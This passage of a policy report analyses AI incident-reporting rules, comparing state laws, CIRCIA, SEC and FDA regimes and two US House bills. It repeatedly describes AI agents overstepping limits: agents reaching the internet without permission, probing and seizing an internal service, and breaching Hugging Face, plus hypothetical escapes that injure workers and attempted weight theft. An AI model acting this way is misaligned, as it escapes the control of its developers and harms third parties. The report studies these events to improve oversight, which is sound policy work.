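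Much of the argument has been about scope. CISA estimated that its proposal would apply to about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Commenters warned that the proposal's definition of an incident would flood the agency with low-impact reports, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). Many of them would have to file those reports and so had an interest in a narrower rule, but their prediction is plausible given how many reports the FDA receives. They also objected to reporting the same incident to several agencies. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, has said that officials paid a lot of attention to fitting the final rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize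 incident reporting* (2026).

CIRCIA might apply to some AI developers too. Information technology is one of its 16 sectors, and the theft of a large developer's model weights could well count as a substantial loss of confidentiality. If the final rule keeps that wording and covers the developer, the developer would have to report the theft to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, even if nobody had been hurt.

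CIRCIA requires the organisation whose systems suffered the incident to report it. In a case like the July 2026 breach, Hugging Face would have to report the attack on its servers, if the rule covered it, while OpenAI would have to report the takeover of its own research cluster. CIRCIA would not clearly require OpenAI to report what its agents did to someone else. Its definition of an incident also covers only an event that "actually jeopardizes" information or a system, so a model's failed attempt to steal its own weights would probably not count.

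### Four business days after a finding of materiality

US securities rules require a public company to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of determining that the incident is material to investors, as CNA explains. How soon disclosure follows the incident therefore depends largely on when the company makes that determination.

Suppose a listed electricity company has strong evidence at 9 a.m. on Monday 3 May 2027 that an intruder controls some of its equipment. On Monday 24 May, after estimating the cost, it concludes that the incident is material. Its report to CISA is due at 9 a.m. on 6 May if CIRCIA's rule is in force and covers the company. Its disclosure to investors is due on 28 May, 22 days later.

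The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies to decide whether an incident is material without unreasonable delay after discovering it, so that a board can't postpone reporting by putting off the question until the next quarter. But "unreasonable" leaves room for argument, as "without undue delay" does in the EU's AI Act.

The later start suits the SEC's purpose. Investors trade based on a public filing, which has to describe the incident's likely effect on the company's finances, and a mistaken filing could cost them money. An agency trying to warn other power companies needs to know much sooner, and it can keep an uncertain report confidential. AI incident reports go to governments and stay out of public records in the three states, so there is little reason for the deadline to wait until the company has reached a conclusion.

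### Reporting in stages

A company usually knows little about the cause of an incident when it reports within 72 hours, but if it waits for a full explanation, its report may come too late for anyone to respond. Most of these regimes address this by asking for different information at different times.

| Regime | Is injury or financial loss necessary? | Clock starts | First report | Later information |
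|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, ordinary report | No, a dangerous malfunction is enough | Any employee learns of it | 30 days | Compulsory supplement |
| FDA, urgent report | No | A responsible employee sees the need for action | 5 working days | Compulsory supplement |
| GDPR | No, a risk to people is enough | Awareness | 72 hours, where feasible | In phases, without undue further delay |
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | No, a substantial incident is enough | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | Supplemental reports |
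| SEC | No, but the incident must be material | Determination of materiality | 4 business days | Amended filing |

CISA would first ask the electricity company which equipment the intruder controls, how they got in, and whether they are still there. The company can answer some of these questions on the first day. It may need a month to work out why its monitoring failed, but CISA can warn other companies without that answer. CISA could later use the full explanation to compare the attack with similar ones.

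Staged reporting can fail if a company uses the first report only to say that it is still investigating. The FDA discourages this by requiring a device maker that files an incomplete report to explain what is missing and how it tried to find it, and to send the missing information once it has it. Similarly, the GDPR requires an organisation that takes longer than 72 hours to report a breach to give reasons for the delay.

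California, New York and Illinois have adopted only part of this approach, since updates are optional there but compulsory under the EU Code. A state that requires a report within 72 hours but leaves updates optional may receive only preliminary accounts of incidents. Shorter deadlines therefore increase the need for a compulsory second report.

### Where AI differs

Only a few companies train frontier models, whereas the FDA receives reports from thousands of device manufacturers, including 3,028 in the BMJ study alone. If three device makers can account for half of all late reports, one slow AI developer could badly distort a state's picture of AI incidents. Confidentiality is also harder to protect, because a pilot's report is difficult to trace among nearly 9,000 others filed the same month, but engineers at rival companies might easily guess which developer had 1,200 agents sharing an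 unauthorised message board.

Fewer companies would probably send fewer reports, and the states' narrow triggers would exclude almost all the incidents behind OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations. An office that receives five reports a year cannot look for statistical patterns as NASA does. It would learn more by investigating each event thoroughly, as accident investigators do. The NTSB learned of the near miss before TWA 514 by investigating the crash rather than from reports.

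Reports are also easier to compare when everyone agrees on what a failure is. A medical device malfunctions when it does not meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. An infusion pump, for example, has a stated dose and margin of error. A general-purpose model has no comparable specification for most of what people ask it to do, so a rule requiring developers to report every malfunction could cover anything from a wrong date to an attempted escape. In November 2026, CISA built MITRE ATT&CK, a shared vocabulary for attackers' methods, into its reporting form so that it could connect related incidents. There is not yet an agreed equivalent for the ways an AI agent exceeds its limits.

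*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* links 823 AI devices to just 943 incident reports between 2010 and 2023. The devices may be safe, or their failures may be hard to recognise. A nurse can see that a pump is broken, but if a program misses a tumour in a scan, the hospital may blame the disease or the doctor without suspecting the software.

The developer also holds nearly all the evidence. After an aviation incident, air traffic controllers and the crew of another aircraft may have seen the same event. A hospital keeps the faulty pump and may report what happened even if the manufacturer does not. When a model's escape attempt fails inside its developer's network, there is usually no outside witness. The developer's own engineers are in the position closest to a pilot's, and a confidential channel to a neutral body could help them report what the company has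 not. But the FAA can promise a pilot leniency because it controls the penalty the pilot fears. An engineer is more likely to fear losing a job, and a safety agency's promise not to fine anyone would not remove that fear.

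## Federal bills and proposals to require reports before harm occurs

Two bills in the US House of Representatives would require developers to report dangerous events before any harm occurs. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, from June 2026, gives them seven days. The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan on 23 July, gives them 72 hours. Either bill would very probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, and perhaps the warning signs weeks earlier. Neither had become law by early December 2026. In its July form, the FRONTIER Act would also have stopped states from enforcing their own reporting duties.

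### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced his bill on 25 June, more than two weeks before the breach. His press release, Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, complains that the United States has had no clear and formal way to learn when something goes wrong with advanced AI. PYMNTS, relaying Reuters, reports that he called the bill an early-warning mechanism. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) makes these things reportable to the Secretary of Commerce:

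- a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access;
- unauthorised access to weights, theft of weights, and attempted theft that had a credible prospect of success;
- capabilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks, or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious implications for security or public safety;
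- near misses that the developer's own safeguards did not prevent.

Commerce could add other events by regulation. Nothing on the list requires an injury or any damage.

The near-miss clause covers an incident that was reasonably likely, would have posed a serious risk, and was avoided only through luck or someone else's conduct. If a developer left a model's weights on an unprotected server for a weekend and nobody found them, the developer would have to report the mistake because only luck prevented a theft. If the server's password had kept out an intruder, the clause would not apply because the safeguard worked, but the developer might still have to report an attempted theft.

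The capability triggers resemble the one that California dropped from SB 53. A deadline is harder to apply to them than to a theft, which happens on a particular day, because a model's skill at finding software flaws emerges over weeks of testing and then persists. The bill doesn't specify whether a developer reports such a skill once or again with each new model that has it.

The seven days start when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that a reportable event has occurred. This is slightly weaker than Illinois's standard, which requires only that the developer has learned enough facts to justify a belief. Under Moran's wording, a company could argue that it had the facts but had not yet formed the belief.

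Other parts of the bill would fix weaknesses in the state laws. Developers would have to state when they discovered the incident, so that Commerce could measure late reporting, and send supplemental reports as they learned more. Commerce would also have to require faster reports of imminent or ongoing dangers, though the bill doesn't specify how many hours developers would have. The department would inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report of such a danger.

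The bill has no computing threshold. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to decide which models and developers the bill covers, so its scope would depend heavily on rules not yet written.

### The FRONTIER Act's four triggers

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft with four colleagues on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft covered subjects ranging from workforce training to international standards, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes, and gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, kept mainly the rules for frontier models and cut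 the deadline to 72 hours.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a critical safety incident using the states' four triggers, but it makes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and loss of control reportable even if they cause no harm. The deception trigger is practically the same as California's. Only the catastrophic-harm trigger still requires harm, so three of the four triggers can be met before anyone is hurt, compared with one in the state laws.

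In the hypothetical escape, staff discover the escape on day 10, and it injures a worker on day 40. The FRONTIER Act would require a report by day 13, and Moran's bill would require one by day 17.

The change also makes the 24-hour emergency rule more useful, a rule the FRONTIER Act shares with the states. Unlike California's version, the Act's rule would clearly apply if someone stole a model's weights and announced an attack for the next morning, because the theft alone is a critical safety incident under the Act.

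The weights trigger may now be too broad because, like the July 2025 draft of SB 53, it has no test of seriousness, such as SB 1047's requirement of a demonstrable increase in risk. But it does not cover failed thefts. If a security system stopped a model before it could open the weight files, Moran's bill would very likely require a report, while the FRONTIER Act would require one only if the attempt counted as a loss of control.

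Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to review each one. State attorneys general could opt in to receive them. The reports could be as brief as those under state law. Developers could amend their reports, but the bill does not clearly require them to.

### The Hugging Face breach under both bills

The table shows how the two bills would have applied to the events that OpenAI's staff noticed between May and July 2026, if both had been in force and had covered the models involved.

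| What staff noticed | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: agents on the internet without permission | Very likely reportable, by 2 June | By 29 May, if this was a loss of control |
| 27 June: agents probing OpenAI's research network | Probably reportable, by 4 July | By 30 June, if this was a loss of control |
| 5 July: agents in control of an internal service | Probably reportable, by 12 July | Probably reportable, by 8 July |
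| 20 July: OpenAI's agents linked to the breach | Reportable, by 27 July | Reportable, by 23 July |

The attack began on 11 July. Under either bill, Commerce would have received reports of the May events more than five weeks earlier. A report of the 5 July takeover would have arrived three days before the attack under a 72-hour deadline, but on the second day of the attack under a seven-day deadline.

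OpenAI's best defence would be the exception for evaluations in Moran's bill. The exception applies only if a test designed to elicit the behaviour was its sole cause, the model was not in production deployment, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. OpenAI could point to the guardrails on its public products. But the exception probably would not apply, because the test was not meant to make agents break into another company and one of the two models was already on sale. The exception could not cover the May events, because they happened in training.

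Moran's bill would cover the unreleased prototype that did most of the hacking only if the Commerce Department designated it as a covered model. Officials cannot individually designate a model they do not know about, so the department would have to set general thresholds that a model could meet before release.

The FRONTIER Act's exception for evaluations applies only to the deception trigger, so it would not excuse OpenAI from reporting a loss of control. The breach was clearly a loss of control, but it is less clear whether the earlier events were. An agent that reaches the internet against its instructions has gone outside its limits, but OpenAI could argue that it still had control because it could switch the model off.

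### What the FRONTIER Act would do to state reporting laws

Section 9 of the July text bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. This displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption. The June draft would have preempted state laws for three years. The July text covers fewer subjects but has no time limit.

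The word "new" has two possible readings. It could mean obligations that a state creates after the federal act passes, in which case California's duty, in force since January 2026, would remain in force. Or it could mean any obligation beyond those in the federal act, in which case the California, New York and Illinois duties would all be preempted. The sponsors intended the second reading. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives those three states' laws as examples of what the clause is meant to preempt. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, describes it as taking precedence over "new state laws", which is closer to the first reading. A court would start from the text, which supports either reading.

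The federal act would also displace state rules on incidents that it does not itself require developers to report. Section 9 covers state rules on reporting a "material failure of a safety mitigation", but the act requires a report of such a failure only if it also leads to a theft, a loss of control, deception or a catastrophe. New York could not bring back its June 2025 reporting trigger for failed controls, and the federal government would not collect those reports either.

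The act could also leave a temporary gap in reporting. The reporting clause requires developers to file through a mechanism that the Under Secretary has 180 days to build, but Section 9 has no delayed start. If the act became law on 1 March 2027, states might have to stop enforcing their duties that day, and developers might have nowhere to send a federal report until 28 August.

On 19 November, Trahan released a new summary that replaces Section 9 with "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. The sponsors had not released the full text by the end of the month.

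A federal floor might not preserve the existing state duties, because the FRONTIER Act has more protective triggers than any of the three state laws, and none of them has a shorter deadline. The floor would mainly protect laws that states have yet to pass. Its effect is less clear for a law that is stronger in one respect and weaker in another, such as a 24-hour deadline that applies only after an injury. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide whether a state law is more protective, and the answer could determine how much protection the floor gives state laws.

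Moran's bill has no preemption clause, so developers would report to both Commerce and the states. The states could reduce the duplication by using their power to accept an equivalent federal standard. California might accept Moran's seven-day deadline, but New York and Illinois probably would not. The FRONTIER Act's deadline would satisfy all three states, and its annual audits of large developers might meet Illinois's audit condition. Even if Congress dropped Section 9, developers could therefore still file a single federal report in most cases, with a copy to New York.

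### GovAI's seven recommendations

The most detailed list of proposed changes comes from outside Congress, in a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for GovAI, dated 18 September 2026. Kara argues that although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, the public learned of the year's incidents through independent researchers, government evaluators, and disclosures by AI companies and their victims. The table compares his seven recommendations with the two bills.

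| Recommendation | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Include near misses | Yes | Partly: harmless thefts and losses of control, but not every failed attempt |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | Mostly, with an exception for some evaluations | Yes, except deception in a test designed to elicit it |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | No, though Commerce could subpoena records to check compliance | Not in the reporting section |
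| Make it easier to trace an agent to its source | No | No |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | No | Only for redacted material and audit reports |
| Try out safe harbours for candid, early reports | Yes, as a permanent limit on how officials and courts may use reports | No |
| Require plans to fix failures, check on them and share lessons | Partly, through updates on what the developer is doing | Partly, through a yearly anonymised summary |

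Neither bill addresses how to trace agents to their developer, and a developer's deadline can't start until someone makes that connection. OpenAI took until 20 July to link its own agents to the breach that Hugging Face had announced four days earlier.

Independent investigation is the most expensive of the seven and perhaps the most valuable. METR and Redwood investigated the July breach on terms agreed with OpenAI, whereas a law requiring an investigation could set its scope without the developer's consent. Moran's bill comes closest to such a law because it would let Commerce demand records and testimony. But Commerce would have that power to check whether a developer had obeyed the reporting rules, not to find out why a model escaped.

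### Whether dangerous events come before disasters

The case for requiring reports before harm occurs holds only if dangerous events tend to precede disasters, a law can define those events, developers will report them, and officials can do something useful with the reports.

The best-known support for the claim about precursors comes from aviation, where a near miss occurred six weeks before the crash of TWA 514. In a comparable AI case, warning signs appeared at OpenAI in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

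The objection is that true precursors are rare and look obvious only afterwards. OpenAI's review of old runs led it to notify more than 100 organisations, and most of those events have led to no publicly known serious harm. Suppose developers report 1,000 dangerous events a year, ten of which would lead to disaster if nobody acted. If officials correctly flag eight of the ten and wrongly flag 5% of the other 990, they will have about 58 cases to pursue, of which about one in seven will be true precursors. If they wrongly flag 20%, they will have about 206 cases, and only about one in 26 will be true precursors.

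A small team could pursue all 58 cases a year in this invented example, and missing one of the eight could lead to extreme harm. A false alarm may also reveal a fault that let a model out, which is worth fixing even if the model did no damage. Reports can be more useful for models than for aircraft because a developer may run thousands of copies of the same model, and the others may soon do what one copy did. That advantage shrinks as developers replace their models, which is another reason to want reports quickly.

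The claim does not hold for every disaster. A pre-harm trigger would produce no report if the first sign of danger is the catastrophe itself, as it might be with a model that behaved perfectly until it had a real opportunity to do harm. This limits what such a law can achieve, but a post-harm trigger would do no better in that case.

### Whether a law can define them

The FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control", its weakest phrase. The state laws do not define it either, but they require an injury, which keeps most doubtful cases out. The federal bill would drop that requirement, so the duty to report would depend on how the phrase is read. A model that escapes to a rented server has surely left its developer's control, but it is less clear whether a model has done so if it edits four files when a user asked it to edit three. Depending on how cautious they are, a company's lawyers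 might report both incidents or neither. The bill gives the Under Secretary authority over report formats and procedures but no clear power to define the term.

Moran's bill lists kinds of behaviour that would trigger a report. One of them, trying to "circumvent safeguards", could describe a coding agent that retries a blocked command, which may happen many times a day at a large developer. Unlike the weapons and cyberattack triggers, the behaviour trigger does not require a serious risk to national security or public safety.

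Better drafting could solve much of this. Congress could define loss of control as a model acting on a computer system outside its authorised environment, or continuing after staff have tried to stop it. This definition would cover the internet access in May, the takeover on 5 July and the July breach, but not the fourth file. There would still be disputes over borderline cases, particularly about what a developer had authorised, but the developer can check its own records to answer that. Under a post-harm trigger, it may have to find out what happened on strangers' computers. Theft of weights is even easier to define. The vagueness objection therefore supports redrafting the loss-of-control trigger rather than waiting for an injury.

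### Whether developers will report them

A report creates a record that someone may later use against the company. Under the FRONTIER Act, the attorneys general who opt in to receive incident reports could also sue developers for breaking the act's reporting and transparency rules. The reporting section does not stop anyone from using a report in another lawsuit. A near miss may be unknown outside the company, so a company that fears liability could interpret the evidence in its own favor and not report the incident.

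Penalties encourage companies to report, but only if they expect violations to be discovered. The FRONTIER Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation, and Moran's bill allows up to $2 million, so a report ten days late could cost a developer up to $10 million under the first and $20 million under the second. Unlike the penalties in California and New York, these would also apply to small developers.

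Moran's bill adds a safe harbour. Courts could not admit a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty. A victim could still hold the developer liable for the incident by proving the case with other evidence.

This protection may be too generous. If a developer reported that its models had escaped four times in a month, Commerce could use the reports to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk but not to regulate that developer. An order to improve its test environment could count as either mitigation or regulation. The pilot GovAI suggests makes more sense, because officials could see whether the protection brings in more reports before making it permanent. A narrower rule might protect only companies that report on time.

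A safe harbour does not remove a developer's incentive to avoid looking for incidents. Under both bills, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer knows or reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, so a company that never reads its logs has nothing to report, as the late discovery of the Medicare break-in showed. Neither bill's reporting duty includes a duty to monitor. Employees could partly fill this gap by reporting incidents themselves. The June draft would have protected whistleblowers, but the July bill's reporting section contains no such protection. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticises the sponsors for leaving whistleblowers without an avenue to report violations. An engineer could still report an incident through the July bill's confidential channel, which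 is open to the public, but would risk being fired.

Some legislators would rather rely on voluntary reports. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a bill that would have NIST, the federal standards agency, run a voluntary programme and a national database of AI flaws. Such a programme could develop the common definitions that compulsory reporting lacks, but it would be a weak substitute for a legal duty to report, because the companies with the most embarrassing incidents could choose not to take part.

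### Whether officials can use the reports

The number of reports a small office would have to read depends far more on how Congress defines a reportable event than on whether harm must occur first. If each organisation that OpenAI notified counted as a separate incident, one review by a single developer would have led to more than 100 reports. Over three months, that is fewer than two each working day, which a handful of specialists could read. A behaviour trigger with no threshold for seriousness could add thousands more, most of them about blocked commands, and overwhelm the office.

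The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it. An incident report could supply the evidence for such an order, but the reporting section doesn't require the Under Secretary to pass a worrying report on to the Secretary. By contrast, the licensed outside assessors of the very largest developers would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. A similar referral rule for incident reports would be easy to add.

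An order would also do little about stolen weights, because suspending the developer's copy does not affect the thief's. The useful response is to warn likely targets and help the police, which requires speed and contacts more than legal power. For dangers well below the catastrophic threshold, such as agents probing hospital networks, Commerce could call the hospitals after reading the report, but it could not order the developer to stop under this power.

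The claim about developers' willingness to report seems the most doubtful of the four. Better definitions can resolve much of the concern about vagueness and workload, but a company determined not to find its own near misses can evade even a well-drafted trigger. This is a reason to add monitoring and protection for employees. Post-harm triggers have the same problem, since a developer that doesn't watch its agents may not learn of an injury either.

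### Positions in 2026 and the next Congress

Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI named its models as the source of the July attack. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, calls an escape from a developer's testing environment the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Obernolte emphasises timely reporting of serious incidents, and Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, prefers uniform standards to a "fifty-state patchwork". The bill's removal of the harm requirement may be its most important change to incident reporting, but none of the sponsors' statements discusses it.

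OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament this autumn that they would welcome compulsory reporting there. They supported a duty to report in principle but did not commit to a particular trigger. Their position is consistent with a reporting law whether or not it requires an injury before a report is due.

Much of the opposition has been about state law. Industry, civil society and labour groups all objected to the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the draft's three-year freeze in a letter of 16 June. One of them, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, had written a state bill that required incident reports within 15 days. The bill died after the White House said it was "categorically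 opposed", and Fiefia plans to reintroduce it.

At a debate on 1 December, Fiefia argued that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also criticized a three-year preemption clause that was in the June draft but not in the July bill. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wanted a consistent national approach and said that preemption "for its own sake" was not the aim. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. These two positions overlap on incident reporting, because a single federal duty with broad pre-harm triggers would be both uniform and stronger than anything the states have enacted.

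Schruers's association estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that this estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it can't be used to determine what a few incident reports a year would cost.

Both bills have made little visible progress in committee. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) listed no co-sponsors or amendments for Moran's bill in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the other bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for rules on frontier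 models but warns that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

Any bill that has not passed will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Trahan and Obernolte will have to introduce their revised text as a new bill, which gives them a chance to define "loss of control" in it.

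## What regulators and the public learn from incident reports

A developer can satisfy the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois with a report of a few sentences. State officials may share the report with other parts of government, but the reporting clauses give them no power to demand more detail. The public has no right to read the report and gets only an anonymised summary. For an incident in January 2027, the summary is due about a year later in California and New York, and about two years later in Illinois. There is no public record of any incident report filed under California's law, and people have learned of this year's incidents from victims, companies, researchers and journalists.

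### Four items on a form

All three states will use a form with the same four items. In the waterworks case, where an escaped model burst a pump, a developer could fill it in like this:

- **Date:** 1 March 2027.
- **Why the event qualifies:** loss of control of a frontier model caused a bodily injury.
- **Short, plain description:** a model left its test environment and sent commands to a pump at a waterworks, which burst and injured an engineer.
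- **Associated with internal use:** yes.

That report would probably be complete, but an official reading it would not know how the model got out, whether it was still running, or which other sites it had reached. The last answer is also less informative than it looks, because neither California's act nor Illinois's defines "internal use". A company that took the phrase to mean staff using a model in their daily work might answer "no" for a safety test.

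The EU's rules require developers to report much more than state rules do. The AI Act requires information about possible corrective measures, and the Code of Practice adds an analysis of the root cause and any related near misses the developer has found. The European AI Office would eventually learn why the test environment failed and what the developer did about it, while a state might never learn either.

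### Where a report can go next

California's Office of Emergency Services takes the reports through its cybersecurity centre, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the office's web page for confidential filings. A cybersecurity unit is a sensible choice to read a report about an escaped model first, but a report about a pathogen would need other experts. The table shows who else in government may see a report.

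| State | Recipient | Officials may pass it to | Risks of sharing, such as exposing trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Officials must "strongly consider" them |
| New York | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Other governmental entities | Officials may consider them |
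| Illinois | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | General Assembly, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Officials must "strongly consider" them |

New York's office will have the most freedom to share reports. New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) allows sharing with "other governmental entities", which is broad enough to include another state and probably a foreign government. If a model injured someone in Australia, New York could send the report to the Australian government, whereas California's officials, following their state's list, would turn first to the US federal government. New York's act also keeps a report exempt from the state's public records law after the office has shared it.

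None of the three lists includes the victim. If a report showed that a model had got into a hospital's network, officials could tell the governor, but no clause clearly authorises them to send the report to the hospital. An exemption from public records requests does not by itself stop an official from calling the hospital, but a cautious official might hesitate. Legislators could easily remove the doubt by adding affected organisations to the lists.

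### Powers to ask questions and penalties for silence

Officials in all three states must review the reports developers send. The reporting clauses don't let them compel documents, interview engineers or inspect computers. New York and Illinois will at least have a named contact at each large developer, but the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets no deadline for developers to answer the state's questions.

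Under New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), New York's office could go further by making rules that ask every developer for the cause of an incident and the repairs. The European Commission already has stronger powers, since it can require documents from a developer and evaluate the model itself.

A state's attorney general can also investigate, as California's is doing over the Hugging Face breach. Legal powers matter because requests alone may achieve little. Mission Local reports that members of Congress have demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail".

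In California, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois will charge up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's act both rule out private lawsuits over these violations, so an injured engineer could not sue over the missing report, though he might sue over the injury on other grounds. If a company with $500 million in annual revenue failed to report one incident in all three states, the penalties for a first violation in each state would total at most $3 million, or 0.6% of that revenue.

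EU fines can be far larger than California's. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a model provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. A company that considered only the fines would take much more care over a report to the EU than over one to California.

### Illinois's auditors

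Illinois will be the first of the three states to require outside audits of the companies. Starting on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, the company must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the company, and the company may not make payment depend on the audit's result.

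An auditor could discover an incident that a developer never reported, but finding unreported incidents isn't the audit's main purpose. The audit covers the act's section on safety frameworks and transparency, while the duty to report incidents is in another section. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its own procedure for "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". The act does not require the auditor to compare the company's logs with the reports it has filed. Confusingly, the clause on equivalent federal laws refers to audits of "critical safety incident reporting" as though Illinois already required them.

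The company must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it may make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also get a redacted copy, so only the auditor and the company might know about a problem described in a redacted paragraph.

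California is moving in a similar direction. Governor Newsom recently signed two bills, one creating a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and the other creating a state registry of AI auditors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). On 18 November, he released recommendations to require independent testing throughout a model's development, expand incident reporting, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. His September order had asked how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations need legislation to take effect, so they do not yet change what California learns from incident reports.

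### The wait for the first public trace

California's annual summaries begin on 1 January 2027, New York's on 1 January 2028, and Illinois's first is due by 1 January 2029. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) and Morrison Foerster confirm the 2029 date for Illinois. Each summary covers incidents officials have reviewed since the previous one. The table shows the wait for a summary after an incident on 1 January 2027, assuming the developer notices and reports the incident promptly and the office publishes its summary on 1 January.

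| State | Summary, if officials review the report in time | Wait | Summary, if they miss that one | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2028 | 365 days | 1 January 2029 | 731 days |
| New York | 1 January 2028 | 365 days | 1 January 2029 | 731 days |
| Illinois | 1 January 2029 | 731 days | 1 January 2030 | 1,096 days |

For an incident on 31 January, each wait is 30 days shorter. The waits have no maximum, because none of the acts sets a deadline for reviewing a report, and a developer may not notice an incident for months. New York's wait could also be longer if its office decided that a summary "beginning" on 1 January 2028 could appear at any time that year.

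The acts only require officials to send the summaries to the governor and legislators, though KPMG calls them public. They will probably appear online anyway. California's Office of Emergency Services already keeps a public list of such documents, *Reports to the Legislature*, and the first AI summary may well appear there.

The summaries could also contain very little detail. All three states must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. California's summaries only have to include anonymised, combined information about incidents. New York and Illinois will also include other information their offices consider relevant to the safety of frontier models, and any changes they recommend to the law. Either state could usefully explain a recurring kind of failure without describing any one event in detail.

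In the EU, the Code's reporting commitment sets no deadline for informing the public. So far, the public has learned of OpenAI's and Anthropic's notifications to the Commission mainly through officials' answers to journalists' questions.

### Hiding one company among a few

KPMG believes only a few companies may currently meet the thresholds in the state laws, though it expects the number could rise rapidly by 2030. New York and Illinois will also publish lists of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. Anyone trying to identify the company behind an incident will therefore start with a short list.

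Combining incidents in a summary hides a company's identity only if there are several incidents to combine. Suppose the list has eight companies and a summary mentions one incident, in which a model under test injured a technician. A reader has a one-in-eight chance of guessing the company. If only two of the eight have laboratories where a model controls machinery, the chance rises to one in two, and a local news story about an accident could reveal which one it was.

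The other companies could make identification even easier. A developer with no incidents has good reason to say so, because customers may otherwise suspect it. Once seven of the eight have denied involvement, the public can identify the eighth even if no official names it.

Officials could respond by publishing only totals, or by hiding any total below five, as health statisticians often do with small groups of patients. With so few developers and such narrow reporting triggers, that could leave the summary empty. A more useful summary would describe how the model escaped and what fixed the problem, but leave out the date, the product and the place. Some readers would still guess the company, but the description would be useful to them even if they guessed wrong.

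### The case for secrecy and its limits

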